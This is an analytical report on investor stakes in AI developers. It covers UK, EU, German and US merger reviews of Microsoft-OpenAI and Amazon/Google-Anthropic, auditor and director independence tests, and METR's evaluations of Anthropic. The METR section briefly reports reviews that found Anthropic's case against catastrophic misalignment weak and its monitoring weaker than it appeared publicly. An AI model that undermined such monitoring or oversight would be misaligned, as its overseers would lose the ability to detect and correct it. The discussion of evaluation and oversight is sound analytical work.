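The CMA must also show that the deal is large enough and recent enough. In 2024, the company receiving the investment needed UK sales above £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA generally has four months to act on a completed deal, starting when the deal is completed or when the important facts become public, whichever is later.

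| Jurisdiction | Influence the investor must gain | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Material influence | Minimum UK sales or market share; four-month limit |
| Germany | Competitively significant influence | Minimum turnover or deal value; enough business in Germany |
| European Union | Decisive influence, on a lasting basis | Minimum turnover |
| United States | None | Likely harm to competition |

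Section 7 of the US Clayton Act forbids a company to buy any part of another's shares, whatever level of control they give, if the effect may be "substantially to lessen competition". The act exempts a buyer that holds shares "solely for investment" and does not use them, "by voting or otherwise", to reduce competition. Amazon and Google would have trouble relying on this exemption, because US officials have long treated an investor's competing with the company as a sign that the investor is not passive. Without the exemption, their stakes would still be lawful unless the government or a private plaintiff proved likely harm to competition.

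The closest precedent is the Supreme Court's 1957 decision against the chemical company du Pont, which had bought 23% of General Motors four decades earlier and sold it paint and fabrics. The court ruled the stake unlawful because it helped du Pont win General Motors' business over other suppliers. A supplier's minority stake in its customer can therefore break US law, and the government can sue many years after the purchase. But du Pont's shares carried votes, and General Motors bought about two-thirds of its paint from du Pont. Amazon, by contrast, has no vote at Anthropic, and Anthropic buys computing from several rival suppliers.

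Nonvoting shares also make a deal less visible to US authorities. Companies must report large purchases of voting shares before completing them but generally don't have to report purchases of nonvoting shares.

### Three UK decisions, three reasons

| | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic | Microsoft and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of decision | 27 September 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 5 March 2025 |
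| Did the investor have material influence? | Undecided | No | Yes, since 2019 |
| Why the case ended | UK sales and market share were too small | Google had not reached the lowest level of control | Microsoft had not moved up to de facto control |
| Other questions left open | Effect on competition | Market share; effect on competition | UK sales and market share; effect on competition |

The CMA found that the investor lacked influence only in the Google case. It had no power to review Amazon's partnership, whether or not Amazon had influence, and it found that Microsoft had a great deal of influence but that it was too late to review it. News reports tended to miss this distinction. For example, the Jersey Evening Post ran the headline *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*, although the CMA had found that it had no jurisdiction.

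### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

The Microsoft case began when OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Microsoft hired Altman and offered jobs to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would change. On 8 December, the CMA opened its investigation into whether Microsoft now controlled OpenAI.

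The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes a smaller role for Microsoft in these events, concluding that it had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver". Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal less than an hour before it became public, and had very little direct contact with the directors afterwards. It gave its views on the new board only through Altman. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff also put pressure on the board.

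Microsoft's formal rights did not amount to control either. It could veto certain decisions, but mainly to protect its investment, as financial investors usually can. Agreements signed in 2019 and 2021 allowed it to appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit parent, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements left out that right.

The contracts gave Microsoft much more influence than its formal rights did. Because Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing, it could put what the CMA called "significant pressure" on the company. Microsoft's position affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with businesses that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its product on OpenAI's publicly sold service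 instead. The CMA blacked out much of its account of this episode, so readers cannot tell whether Microsoft blocked the collaboration.

OpenAI changed its account during the investigation. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control over it. In September 2024 it made a new submission about Microsoft's position in five critical inputs to its business, which the CMA blacked out, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position. OpenAI was by then negotiating its restructuring and computing supply with Microsoft, so it had a reason to stress Microsoft's power, but the CMA found support for the new account in both companies' internal documents.

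Microsoft admitted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The admission did Microsoft little harm and may have helped it, because the CMA was years too late to review influence gained in 2019 and could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

The CMA found that Microsoft had not gained de facto control of OpenAI. OpenAI had raised money from new investors, made deals with other companies and sought computing elsewhere, sometimes against Microsoft's interests. The CMA also relied heavily on the right of first refusal that had replaced much of Microsoft's exclusivity six weeks earlier. The investigation may have encouraged Microsoft to loosen its terms, although OpenAI's need for more capacity than Microsoft would supply is a simpler explanation.

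The CMA had twice before decided not to investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, the CMA saw no reason to investigate because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a note about new agreements, under which it had just invested another $10 billion. The CMA again declined, reasoning that Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and that the new agreements did not change this. The larger investment therefore went unreviewed because of the smaller one, even though ChatGPT was already on the market.

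Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, warned that nobody should read the decision as "a clean bill of health", according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*. Critics told the BBC that the result reflected a changed political climate. Two months earlier, the government had replaced the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. The timing gives the critics some grounds for suspicion, but the law's limits are enough to explain the decision, which does not read like an attempt to please Microsoft.

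### Amazon's and Google's rights at Anthropic

The CMA decided the Amazon case on size. Its *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) records that Anthropic's UK sales in its last financial year were below £70 million. They could hardly have been higher, because £70 million was worth about $88 million at the exchange rate the CMA used in the Google case, and Anthropic's worldwide revenue in 2023 was only $41 million. The CMA also measured the companies' combined share of UK supply in various ways, and it was below 25% in each.

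The CMA therefore left open whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, which Amazon denied throughout. It thought that Amazon's computing contract, its distribution agreement and its right to advise Anthropic's management could all, in principle, contribute to a finding of material influence.

According to the CMA's earlier summary, *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, Anthropic also had to tell Amazon first about any potential change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer within a set time. The CMA blacked out this clause in the full text of its decision. Such a right can discourage other buyers, because a company that spends months preparing a bid may only give Amazon a price to beat. Amazon may no longer have this right, and it would matter less now because the founders' special share makes a takeover impossible without their support.

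Decisions by the UK's CMA show that Amazon and Google both had the right to be consulted by Anthropic on what the CMA calls "significant business issues". Google's right came from a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of the letter's terms only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon. Staff at the FTC (2025) reported only that at least one of the partnerships they studied included consultation rights, without naming the companies.

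In the Google case, the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) does decide the question of influence, finding that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. Google had no right to a board seat, its shares had no votes, and any notes it converted would also become nonvoting shares. It could consult Anthropic's management, but so could other investors, whose interests might differ from Google's. The contracts did not require Anthropic to get Google's consent before acting.

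The CMA also found that Anthropic seemed to have arranged its supplies to avoid depending on one company. Anthropic used Amazon as its primary cloud provider, sold Claude through several channels and kept raising money from other investors. The companies' internal documents showed a lot of contact between Google and Anthropic, but mostly about technical work. The CMA saw no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google when setting its commercial policy.

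This is fairly strong evidence about Google in 2024, because it comes from documents that the companies did not write for publication. It is much weaker evidence about Amazon, which supplied more of Anthropic's computing and had the right to make a counteroffer. Amazon's presence was one reason Google lacked influence, but Google's presence might not limit Amazon's influence as much.

Comparing Google's partnership with Anthropic to Microsoft's with OpenAI suggests that a developer's dependence on its partner matters more than the partner's votes. Neither Google nor Microsoft had a seat on the developer's board, and both had contact with its managers. Microsoft had influence because OpenAI relied on it for nearly all its computing and had given it wide rights over its technology, while Anthropic could also turn to Amazon.

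### The European and German positions

European Union merger law applies only when an investor gains lasting control, a stricter test than the UK's. In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that Microsoft had not gained such control of OpenAI. The European Commission continued to ask about the partnership's exclusivity terms under separate competition rules on agreements and the conduct of dominant companies, which do not require a merger.

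Germany's lower threshold for merger review, competitively significant influence, resembles the UK's. The Bundeskartellamt, the German competition authority, decided in November 2023 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not fall under merger control, because OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany when Microsoft first gained its influence in 2019. By the time OpenAI did, Microsoft already had that influence.

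Both countries therefore ran into the same difficulty. Under merger law, authorities look for when an investor begins to influence a company, and in these partnerships that happened before the developer had many customers. A test based on current sales will miss some of these investments, because the investor is paying for the company's potential.

### What authorities could still review

Anthropic is no longer too small to meet the UK's sales test. The threshold rose to £100 million in January 2025, or about $126 million at the same exchange rate. Anthropic's revenue that year was $4.6 billion, so it would pass if British customers provided 3% of that revenue.

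However, the CMA cannot reopen the cases on size alone, because it also needs a further increase in influence. For Amazon, it therefore matters whether the company already had material influence in 2024, which the CMA left undecided. If it did, the time for reviewing that step has run out, and the CMA would now have to show de facto control. If it did not, a later investment or contract might have given it material influence, and the CMA could perhaps review that.

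Google's position is clearer because the CMA found in November 2024 that it had no material influence over Anthropic. Google's November 2026 share purchase is unlikely to have changed this, since it added less than 1% of Anthropic and no votes. Its financing and computing agreements are more likely to have done so, because they have grown much larger since 2024. But Anthropic now has more suppliers than it had in 2024 and a very large cash reserve, so a threat to withhold money would have less effect.

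In the United States, the prospects for a case depend partly on politics. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) described the significance of the FTC's staff study as uncertain, because the Trump administration's emphasis on AI innovation seemed to be changing the agency's priorities.

The FTC has since opened an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI, but it concerns consumer protection. Ruberry (2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. The agency sent each company about 50 pages of demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, the FTC also demanded testimony from the company's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

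The legal question in that inquiry is whether the companies treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. The FTC could answer it without considering who owns Anthropic's shares, so a finding in Anthropic's favour would not mean that Amazon's or Google's stake was harmless.

A private lawsuit from September 2026 involves competition law but has little to do with the ownership stakes. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, four consumers rely on public statements by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI business) to allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, whether or not the companies own shares in each other.

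### Do conflicts remain without votes?

Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, repeated her warning about conflicts of interest in the week that Anthropic went public. By then Amazon and Google together owned 28% of the company but held no votes, so Khan evidently does not think nonvoting shares solve the problem.

Amazon has defended its investment by arguing that it adds a competitor. After the UK decision, a spokesperson said the company was "helping to spur entry and competition in generative AI", the Jersey Evening Post reported. Anthropic responded to the Google decision by calling itself "an independent company", according to the East Anglian Daily Times.

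The 2023 US merger guidelines help clarify this dispute by listing three ways a minority stake can harm competition: the investor may influence the company, compete less hard against it, or learn its secrets. Removing the investor's voting rights only partly limits its influence and does not address the other two harms.

The critics' best evidence of influence is Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The CMA found that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" even though it could not appoint a director and had few formal rights. Defenders can best cite the finding that Google had no such influence over Anthropic. An investor without votes can evidently have a lot of influence or very little, so neither side can settle the matter by citing the shareholdings.

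A stake affects the investor's incentive to compete in the same way whether or not the shares carry votes. Suppose a customer moves $100 of spending from Google's Gemini to Claude, and either company would have made $40 of profit on it. Google loses $40 but recovers about $5 through its 13.4% share of Anthropic's profit, so it has slightly less incentive to win the customer back. If Amazon converted all its notes, its 23.6% stake would return about $9 in the same example. These effects are modest but would grow with the stakes.

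Votes make no difference to the third concern either, because a supplier or reseller learns a developer's secrets through its commercial contracts.

Defenders can point out that the investments have not stopped Anthropic from becoming a major rival to its investors' own models. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon and Google, made a related argument to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). CCIA (2024) cited the CMA's own count of more than 300 competitors in foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build AI products, and said there were no credible reports that Anthropic would otherwise have tried to compete with Amazon in cloud computing.

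The count of 300 is weak evidence, because a small model that few people use puts little pressure on Claude or Gemini, which the CMA described as among the leading models worldwide. Anthropic's growth is much better evidence, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the investments. In 2023 Anthropic might have struggled to get enough processors from anyone else, or it might have rented them from the same companies without selling them shares, as it later did with SpaceX.

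Lichtenberg compares the stakes to Microsoft's rescue of Apple in 1997, when Microsoft bought $150 million of nonvoting stock in its struggling rival. Apple survived and became a much stronger competitor, which is the outcome defenders of such investments hope for. But as part of the deal, Apple made Internet Explorer the default browser on its computers. The judge in the US government's later case against Microsoft found that Microsoft had won this concession by threatening to stop making Office for the Mac. Microsoft could pressure Apple without voting rights because Apple needed Office. Anthropic's protection against similar pressure from Amazon or Google is its ability to get computing and customers elsewhere.

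## What independence requires

When the UK's competition authority decided in 2024 that Google had no material influence over Anthropic, Anthropic called itself "an independent company". Its prospectus describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, as an "independent body". In October 2026 the company announced that "independent evaluators" would examine its safety work. "Independent" means something different in each case, so one of these claims could be true while another was false.

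The term "independence" conflates three questions. Can the developer make a decision that its investor dislikes? Does the partner profit when the developer does well? And should anyone treat the partner's opinion of the developer as an outsider's?

The answers can differ for a single company. Anthropic can be independent of Amazon even though Amazon is not independent of Anthropic. Anthropic can act against Amazon's wishes on at least some matters, since its October rules for restricted security models gave Amazon's Bedrock marketplace narrower access than Google's or Microsoft's. But Amazon profits when Anthropic does well. A 1% rise in Anthropic's share price from $83 adds about $1.6 billion to the value of Amazon's stake. Amazon is therefore a poor outside witness on how good or safe Claude is, however well its engineers know the model.

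METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has no known stake in Anthropic and no power to overrule it, and its opinion is much stronger evidence than Amazon's. But METR can study Anthropic's unpublished work only while Anthropic gives it access, and a list of shareholders would not show that dependence.

### Tests for auditors, directors and large shareholders

Other fields have had to turn "independent" into rules that a lawyer can apply. These are the main US ones.

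| Rule | Threshold | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor independence | Any direct investment in the client | Lets investors trust the accounts |
| Independent directors (Nasdaq) | Several, including business payments above 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more | Gives shareholders directors who can oppose management |
| Significant influence | 20% of the voting stock, unless other evidence outweighs it | Decides how an investor reports its stake |
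| Related-party dealings | More than $120,000, with an insider or a holder of over 5% of a voting class | Exposes insiders who deal with their own company |

The auditor rule is the strictest. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualifications of accountants* (2021) requires an auditor to be independent of its client "both in fact and in appearance". The accounting firm, the people who work on the audit and their spouses may not own any of the client's shares, bonds or options. The energy regulator's parallel rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualifications of accountants* (1972), disqualifies an accountant who has "any direct financial interest". Neither rule has a minimum, so even $100 of a client's stock disqualifies an auditor.

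Appearance matters because an honest audit is of little use if nobody believes it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has quoted the Supreme Court's statement that "the public must also perceive [financial statements] as being accurate".

The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, adopted in 2000, covers not only shares in a client but also jobs that link an auditor to a client and other services that the auditor sells. If a client owes large fees for a long time, the auditor may appear to have an interest in the client's results, according to the SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence*. By that reasoning, Broadcom could not audit Anthropic even if it sold all its Anthropic shares, because it is also one of Anthropic's lenders.

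Auditing is an imperfect analogy because auditors check accounts against settled rules, and no such rules exist for the risks of advanced AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Auditors are also less independent than the ban on owning shares in their clients suggests, because those clients pay them. TXCPA's *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022) calls this a "conflicted business model" and notes that investors have often been harmed when auditors gave in to the conflict.

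Stock exchanges have different independence rules for directors. On Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, a director is not independent if they worked for the company in the past three years, or received more than $120,000 from it, excluding board fees, in any twelve months of that period. The payments test in the table applies to a director who is an executive, a partner or the controlling shareholder of a firm that does business with the company. It covers the current year and the three before it. The board must also find that no other relationship would interfere with the director's judgement.

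An auditor has to be independent of the whole company, so owning even 1,000 of its shares would be disqualifying. Nasdaq does not count shares against a director. Its independent directors have to stand up to management on behalf of the shareholders, and owning stock may give them more reason to do so. Whether someone is independent therefore depends on whom they have to be independent of.

An Amazon or Google executive who joined Anthropic's board would pass the 5% test on payments from Anthropic, even though Anthropic could hardly run Claude without the two companies' processors. By Cape Fear Advisors' figures, Anthropic's minimum payments average less than 5% of either company's revenue. The test shows whether a payment matters to the company that receives it, and a supplier can be irreplaceable while earning little of its income from the customer. The executive might still fail on payments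 to Anthropic, if what the two companies pass on from marketplace sales of Claude counts as their payment.

Nasdaq also does not require Anthropic to have a majority of independent directors, because it exempts "controlled companies." Anthropic is one because its founders hold 50.1% of the general vote.

The 20% line was drawn up for accounting, though writers sometimes treat it as the point where an investor gains power over a company. An investor with significant influence normally reports its share of the company's profit or loss instead of changes in the value of its shares, as Microsoft has done with OpenAI. If Amazon had used this method with a 14.6% stake, it would have reported about $83 million of Anthropic's $567 million operating loss in the third quarter.

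Amazon scores zero on this test because its shares have no votes, and it would still score zero if it converted all its notes and owned 23.6% of Anthropic. But a voting stake under 20% doesn't prove independence, because accountants can still find significant influence from other evidence. That evidence includes board seats, exchanges of managers, large transactions between the two companies and dependence on the investor's technology. The last two fit Amazon's relationship with Anthropic fairly well.

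The related-party rule explains why the prospectus sections on large shareholders and insiders leave out Amazon and Google. The SEC wants investors to see when insiders might be steering the company's money to themselves. It defines insiders as directors, executives, their close families, and anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting shares. Anthropic would have to describe a $150,000 consulting contract with a director's sister in the insider section, but it can leave out a $110 billion cloud contract with a nonvoting shareholder.

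The rule is meant to work this way, since Amazon cannot use votes to win itself a generous contract. But Amazon's bargaining power comes from chips, credit and sales, which the rule does not cover. Anthropic discloses the stakes, contracts and conflicts elsewhere in the prospectus, but readers have to piece them together. US accounting rules also define a related party more broadly, to include anyone with enough influence to keep a company from fully pursuing its own interests. The company makes the first judgement about whether a supplier fits that definition.

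### Eighteen ties, four of them named by both sides

Most of Anthropic's partners are listed companies with their own disclosure duties, so it should be possible to check Anthropic's account against theirs. Cape Fear Advisors tried this by comparing the prospectus amendment of 10 November with everything the partners had filed with the SEC in 2026.

| Who names the tie | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
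| Both | 4 | Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale, SpaceX |
| Anthropic only | 8 | Nvidia |
| The partner only | 4 | Akamai |
| Neither | 2 | CoreWeave; the lessor whose warrant Anthropic holds |

The four groups add up to eighteen ties, but the proportion that both sides name depends on how the ties are counted. Nvidia named Anthropic in a quarterly report in November 2025, so starting two months earlier would raise the number that both sides name to five. Google's stake and its cloud contract count as two ties, while Amazon's investment in Anthropic and its cloud contract with the company count as one. Counting Amazon's separately too would probably give six out of nineteen. Either way, a reader with only one side's filings would miss many of the relationships.

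The pattern has a fairly innocent explanation. A listed company has to tell investors what matters to its results, and a contract that is enormous for Anthropic can be minor for Alphabet. Cape Fear Advisors could compare contract size with supplier revenue in seven cases. All four suppliers whose yearly contract value was at least 39% of their revenue named Anthropic somewhere. Akamai called its agreement "no longer immaterial". Alphabet and Microsoft, whose contracts are far smaller relative to revenue, did not name Anthropic in their 2026 filings.

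Amazon is the exception, because it names Anthropic although its contract is the smallest of the seven relative to revenue. The reason might be the size of its investment in Anthropic, which it valued at about a third of its 2025 revenue. But Alphabet's holdings in private companies came to nearly as much, and Alphabet does not name Anthropic.

Even the suppliers that name Anthropic do not always do so in their regular reports. In its quarterly report Broadcom writes "our customer", and SpaceX writes "Customer B". US accounting rules allow this. A company must disclose that a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but it may leave out the customer's name. Of the four companies in the top row, only Amazon named Anthropic in its latest regular report. (Nscale had not yet had to file one.)

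The companies announced most of these relationships to the press, and none is exactly secret, but a press release can leave out any terms the companies choose. These gaps matter most for OpenAI, for which only the partners' side of the record exists.

### Praise from a shareholder, and three harder cases

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it published its partners' comments on the restricted model. It wrote "This is what they've found" but did not mention that six of the eleven partners owned part of Anthropic.

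Praise from people with a stake in a product is much weaker evidence of its quality than their decision not to praise it. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose a company with no ties to a model's developer would praise a good model 80% of the time and a poor one 20% of the time. Its praise makes the odds that the model is good four times higher. If a shareholder would praise a good model 95% of the time and a poor one 75% of the time, its praise raises those odds by only about a quarter. But if the shareholder declines to praise the model, the odds that it is poor become five times higher.

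A company may have reasons to praise a developer's model other than owning shares in the developer. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks have no known stake in Anthropic, but Anthropic was giving them free use of a model that their competitors wanted, and could withdraw it. Amazon owns shares in Anthropic but also sells rival models. Praising Claude might reduce sales of Amazon's Nova models, though the gain on its Anthropic shares would probably be worth more.

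Some of the claims about the model do not depend on anyone's opinion. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, and their maintainers have fixed both. For flaws that were still unfixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details, a short fingerprint computed from a document that changes if even one word of the document changes. Once a flaw is fixed and Anthropic releases the details, outsiders can compute the fingerprint again and confirm that Anthropic had written that exact text in April. This proves that Anthropic knew of the flaw by then, but it doesn't show whether the model found it without help or how many false alarms came with it.

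Owning part of both Anthropic and OpenAI does not make Microsoft a neutral judge between them. An auditor with shares in two competitors could not audit either of them, because the two holdings would not cancel out. Microsoft's interests are also unequal, since a 1% rise in OpenAI's value is worth roughly $2 billion to it and the same rise at Anthropic perhaps $160 million. If Microsoft ranked Anthropic's model above OpenAI's, it would be going against its larger interest, so the ranking would deserve some weight, and more than the opposite ranking would. Microsoft also builds its own models, and its verdict deserves the least weight when it prefers one of those.

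Apple has no known stake in Anthropic, so its opinion of a restricted model should count for more than Amazon's. But it does have other ties to Anthropic. Apple received the model on Anthropic's terms, along with a share of the usage credits, and it normally takes a commission when someone subscribes to Claude inside an iPhone app. These sums are trivial to Apple. A more serious limit on its evidence is that Anthropic chose Apple as a partner. Even if all eleven partners were honest, Anthropic could have picked companies it expected to be impressed.

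The Linux Foundation has no shareholders, so Anthropic cannot buy a stake in it. But Anthropic donated $2.5 million through it to two security efforts, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. The foundation takes in roughly $300 million a year, so the gift was under 1% of its income and would fall well below Nasdaq's 5% line. That is less reassuring for the two efforts, which have much smaller budgets. Alpha-Omega's main backers have also included Microsoft, Google and Amazon, all of which own part of Anthropic. I would trust the foundation on whether a flaw was real, because any competent programmer can check that. I would trust it less on whether Anthropic ran the programme fairly, because it has reasons to avoid criticising Anthropic.

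### METR, a critic that depends on access

METR's October review contrasts with the partners' comments because it criticized the company that commissioned it. The review covered part of the report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, was low in July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

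METR is mostly free of the conflicts that affect Anthropic's shareholders. It says it is funded by donations, and it promises to disclose in its company assessments any conflicts it cannot remove. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not appear to need any particular company's goodwill to pay its staff. METR's *Why donate?* presents independent funding as part of how it keeps its research accurate.

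METR still has some conflicts. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has written that it is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR was open to donations from AI company employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and together supplied less than half of its funding. Several companies also gave it free use of their models for research. A limit of just under half is generous, and Anthropic's listing has made many of its employees much richer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also mentions a recent 5% stock contribution by Anthropic to a public benefit fund. There is no sign that METR takes money from that fund. But if donors like these came to fund much of the work on AI safety, evaluators' budgets could rise and fall with Anthropic's share price even if the evaluators owned no shares.

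Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Six of the eleven Glasswing launch partners would fail this test on equity alone. Anthropic never called those partners evaluators, so it has not broken its own rule, but it is sensible to apply the same test when reading their comments.

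For its evaluations, Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it is in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Accenture is a partner in OpenAI's programme for building security models into products, so it has a business interest in one of Anthropic's rivals. Hugging Face's investors include Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Neither relationship would violate a ban on holding Anthropic's shares, but a reader would want to know about both.

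METR's terms of access changed during the autumn.

| Work | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of 20 October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Veto and redaction; it redacted nothing |
| Arrangement announced 15 October | Access like an employee's, for six people | No veto; some redaction |
| Assessments of 5 November | The private report and extensive other data | Redaction of anything non-public; METR could disclose that it happened |

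The review of 20 October appears out of order because METR had agreed to it before the new terms. Under those terms, Anthropic cannot block METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). But it provides the team's equipment and workspace and can still require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

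Under the better terms, METR saw more evidence, but its readers saw less. In October, Anthropic could have suppressed the whole review but removed nothing. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But much of that evidence had several plausible readings, and outsiders who cannot see it have to trust METR's judgement, which Cotra warns against in a field without settled standards.

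METR could still disagree with Anthropic on some points despite the redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and it has worked from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks METR would have to step aside if it were held to the standard for auditors, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

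The point about authority seems right to me. A bank supervisor can order a bank to stop, whereas METR can only publish. METR has said in the past, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim to be auditing anyone or "providing meaningful oversight". The social ties are a fair reason for caution, but a weaker objection to METR as a witness. METR criticised the methods and monitoring of Anthropic, whose permission it needs, and by the arithmetic above, criticism from someone with a reason to be lenient is strong evidence. Its agreement that the risk was low is rather weaker evidence, since Anthropic wanted that answer.

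### What each remedy would fix

The easiest remedy is to disclose ties beside endorsements. A comment from Amazon about Claude could include a note that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic, supplies its computing and sells its models. US advertising rules already require endorsers to disclose clearly any connection to the seller that could affect how much people believe the endorsement and that the audience would not expect. Disclosure helps readers weigh the opinion, but it does not remove the partner's interest, and few readers know how much to discount the opinion. The note should therefore give the size of the stake, because describing both Cisco and Amazon only as shareholders makes them sound equally conflicted.

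Published admission criteria set out who can get access to a restricted model. A company that Anthropic rejects can compare itself with the criteria and complain if a shareholder with a weaker case was admitted. This only works if Anthropic publishes the criteria before it knows who the candidates are. A rule that favoured "operators of large cloud platforms" would look neutral but admit Amazon, Google and Microsoft every time.

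Recusal means a person with a conflict of interest stays out of the decision. It works well on a board or panel where only a few members are conflicted. Anthropic would find it hard to enforce strictly, because many of the people who could judge an application own Anthropic stock and so gain when the company keeps its suppliers happy. A looser version is practical. Employees who negotiate with Amazon over chips should have no part in deciding whether Amazon gets a restricted model, and those who decide should not report to the negotiators.

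An outside selection panel could remove Anthropic's commercial interest from admissions, but it may be more useful for assigning evaluators. At present Anthropic chooses who evaluates it, and an evaluator that hopes to be hired again has a reason not to be too harsh. If every developer paid a fixed fee into a common fund and the panel assigned the evaluators, a developer could not reward a lenient one with more work. This would avoid the flaw in auditing, where the client picks and pays the auditor. Evaluators could then compare companies, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* began to do with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

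Using reviewers with no financial stake in the company is the only remedy here that produces new outside evidence. METR's experience suggests that barring reviewers from holding shares is not enough. They also need the right to see the underlying evidence, publish their conclusions and disclose what the company made them remove. Where a redaction protects a trade secret, a second reviewer with the same access could check whether the conclusion follows from the hidden evidence, so that readers would not have to rely on one organisation's word alone.

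Anthropic's ability to refuse Amazon or Google something they want depends on its contracts, and none of these measures would make refusing easier. Shorter commitments to the big cloud providers, or a right to move spending between suppliers, would give it more freedom than any panel would. Those terms would cost money, because a supplier that builds a data centre for one customer wants a long commitment in return.

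Evaluators could get more protection with almost no added burden on developers. When a listed US company loses or dismisses its auditor, it must report the change within four business days and describe any recent disagreement over the accounts. An AI developer could promise to do the same for its evaluators. Under such a promise, Anthropic could still end METR's access, but it would have to announce the decision within days and let METR publish its own account of why.
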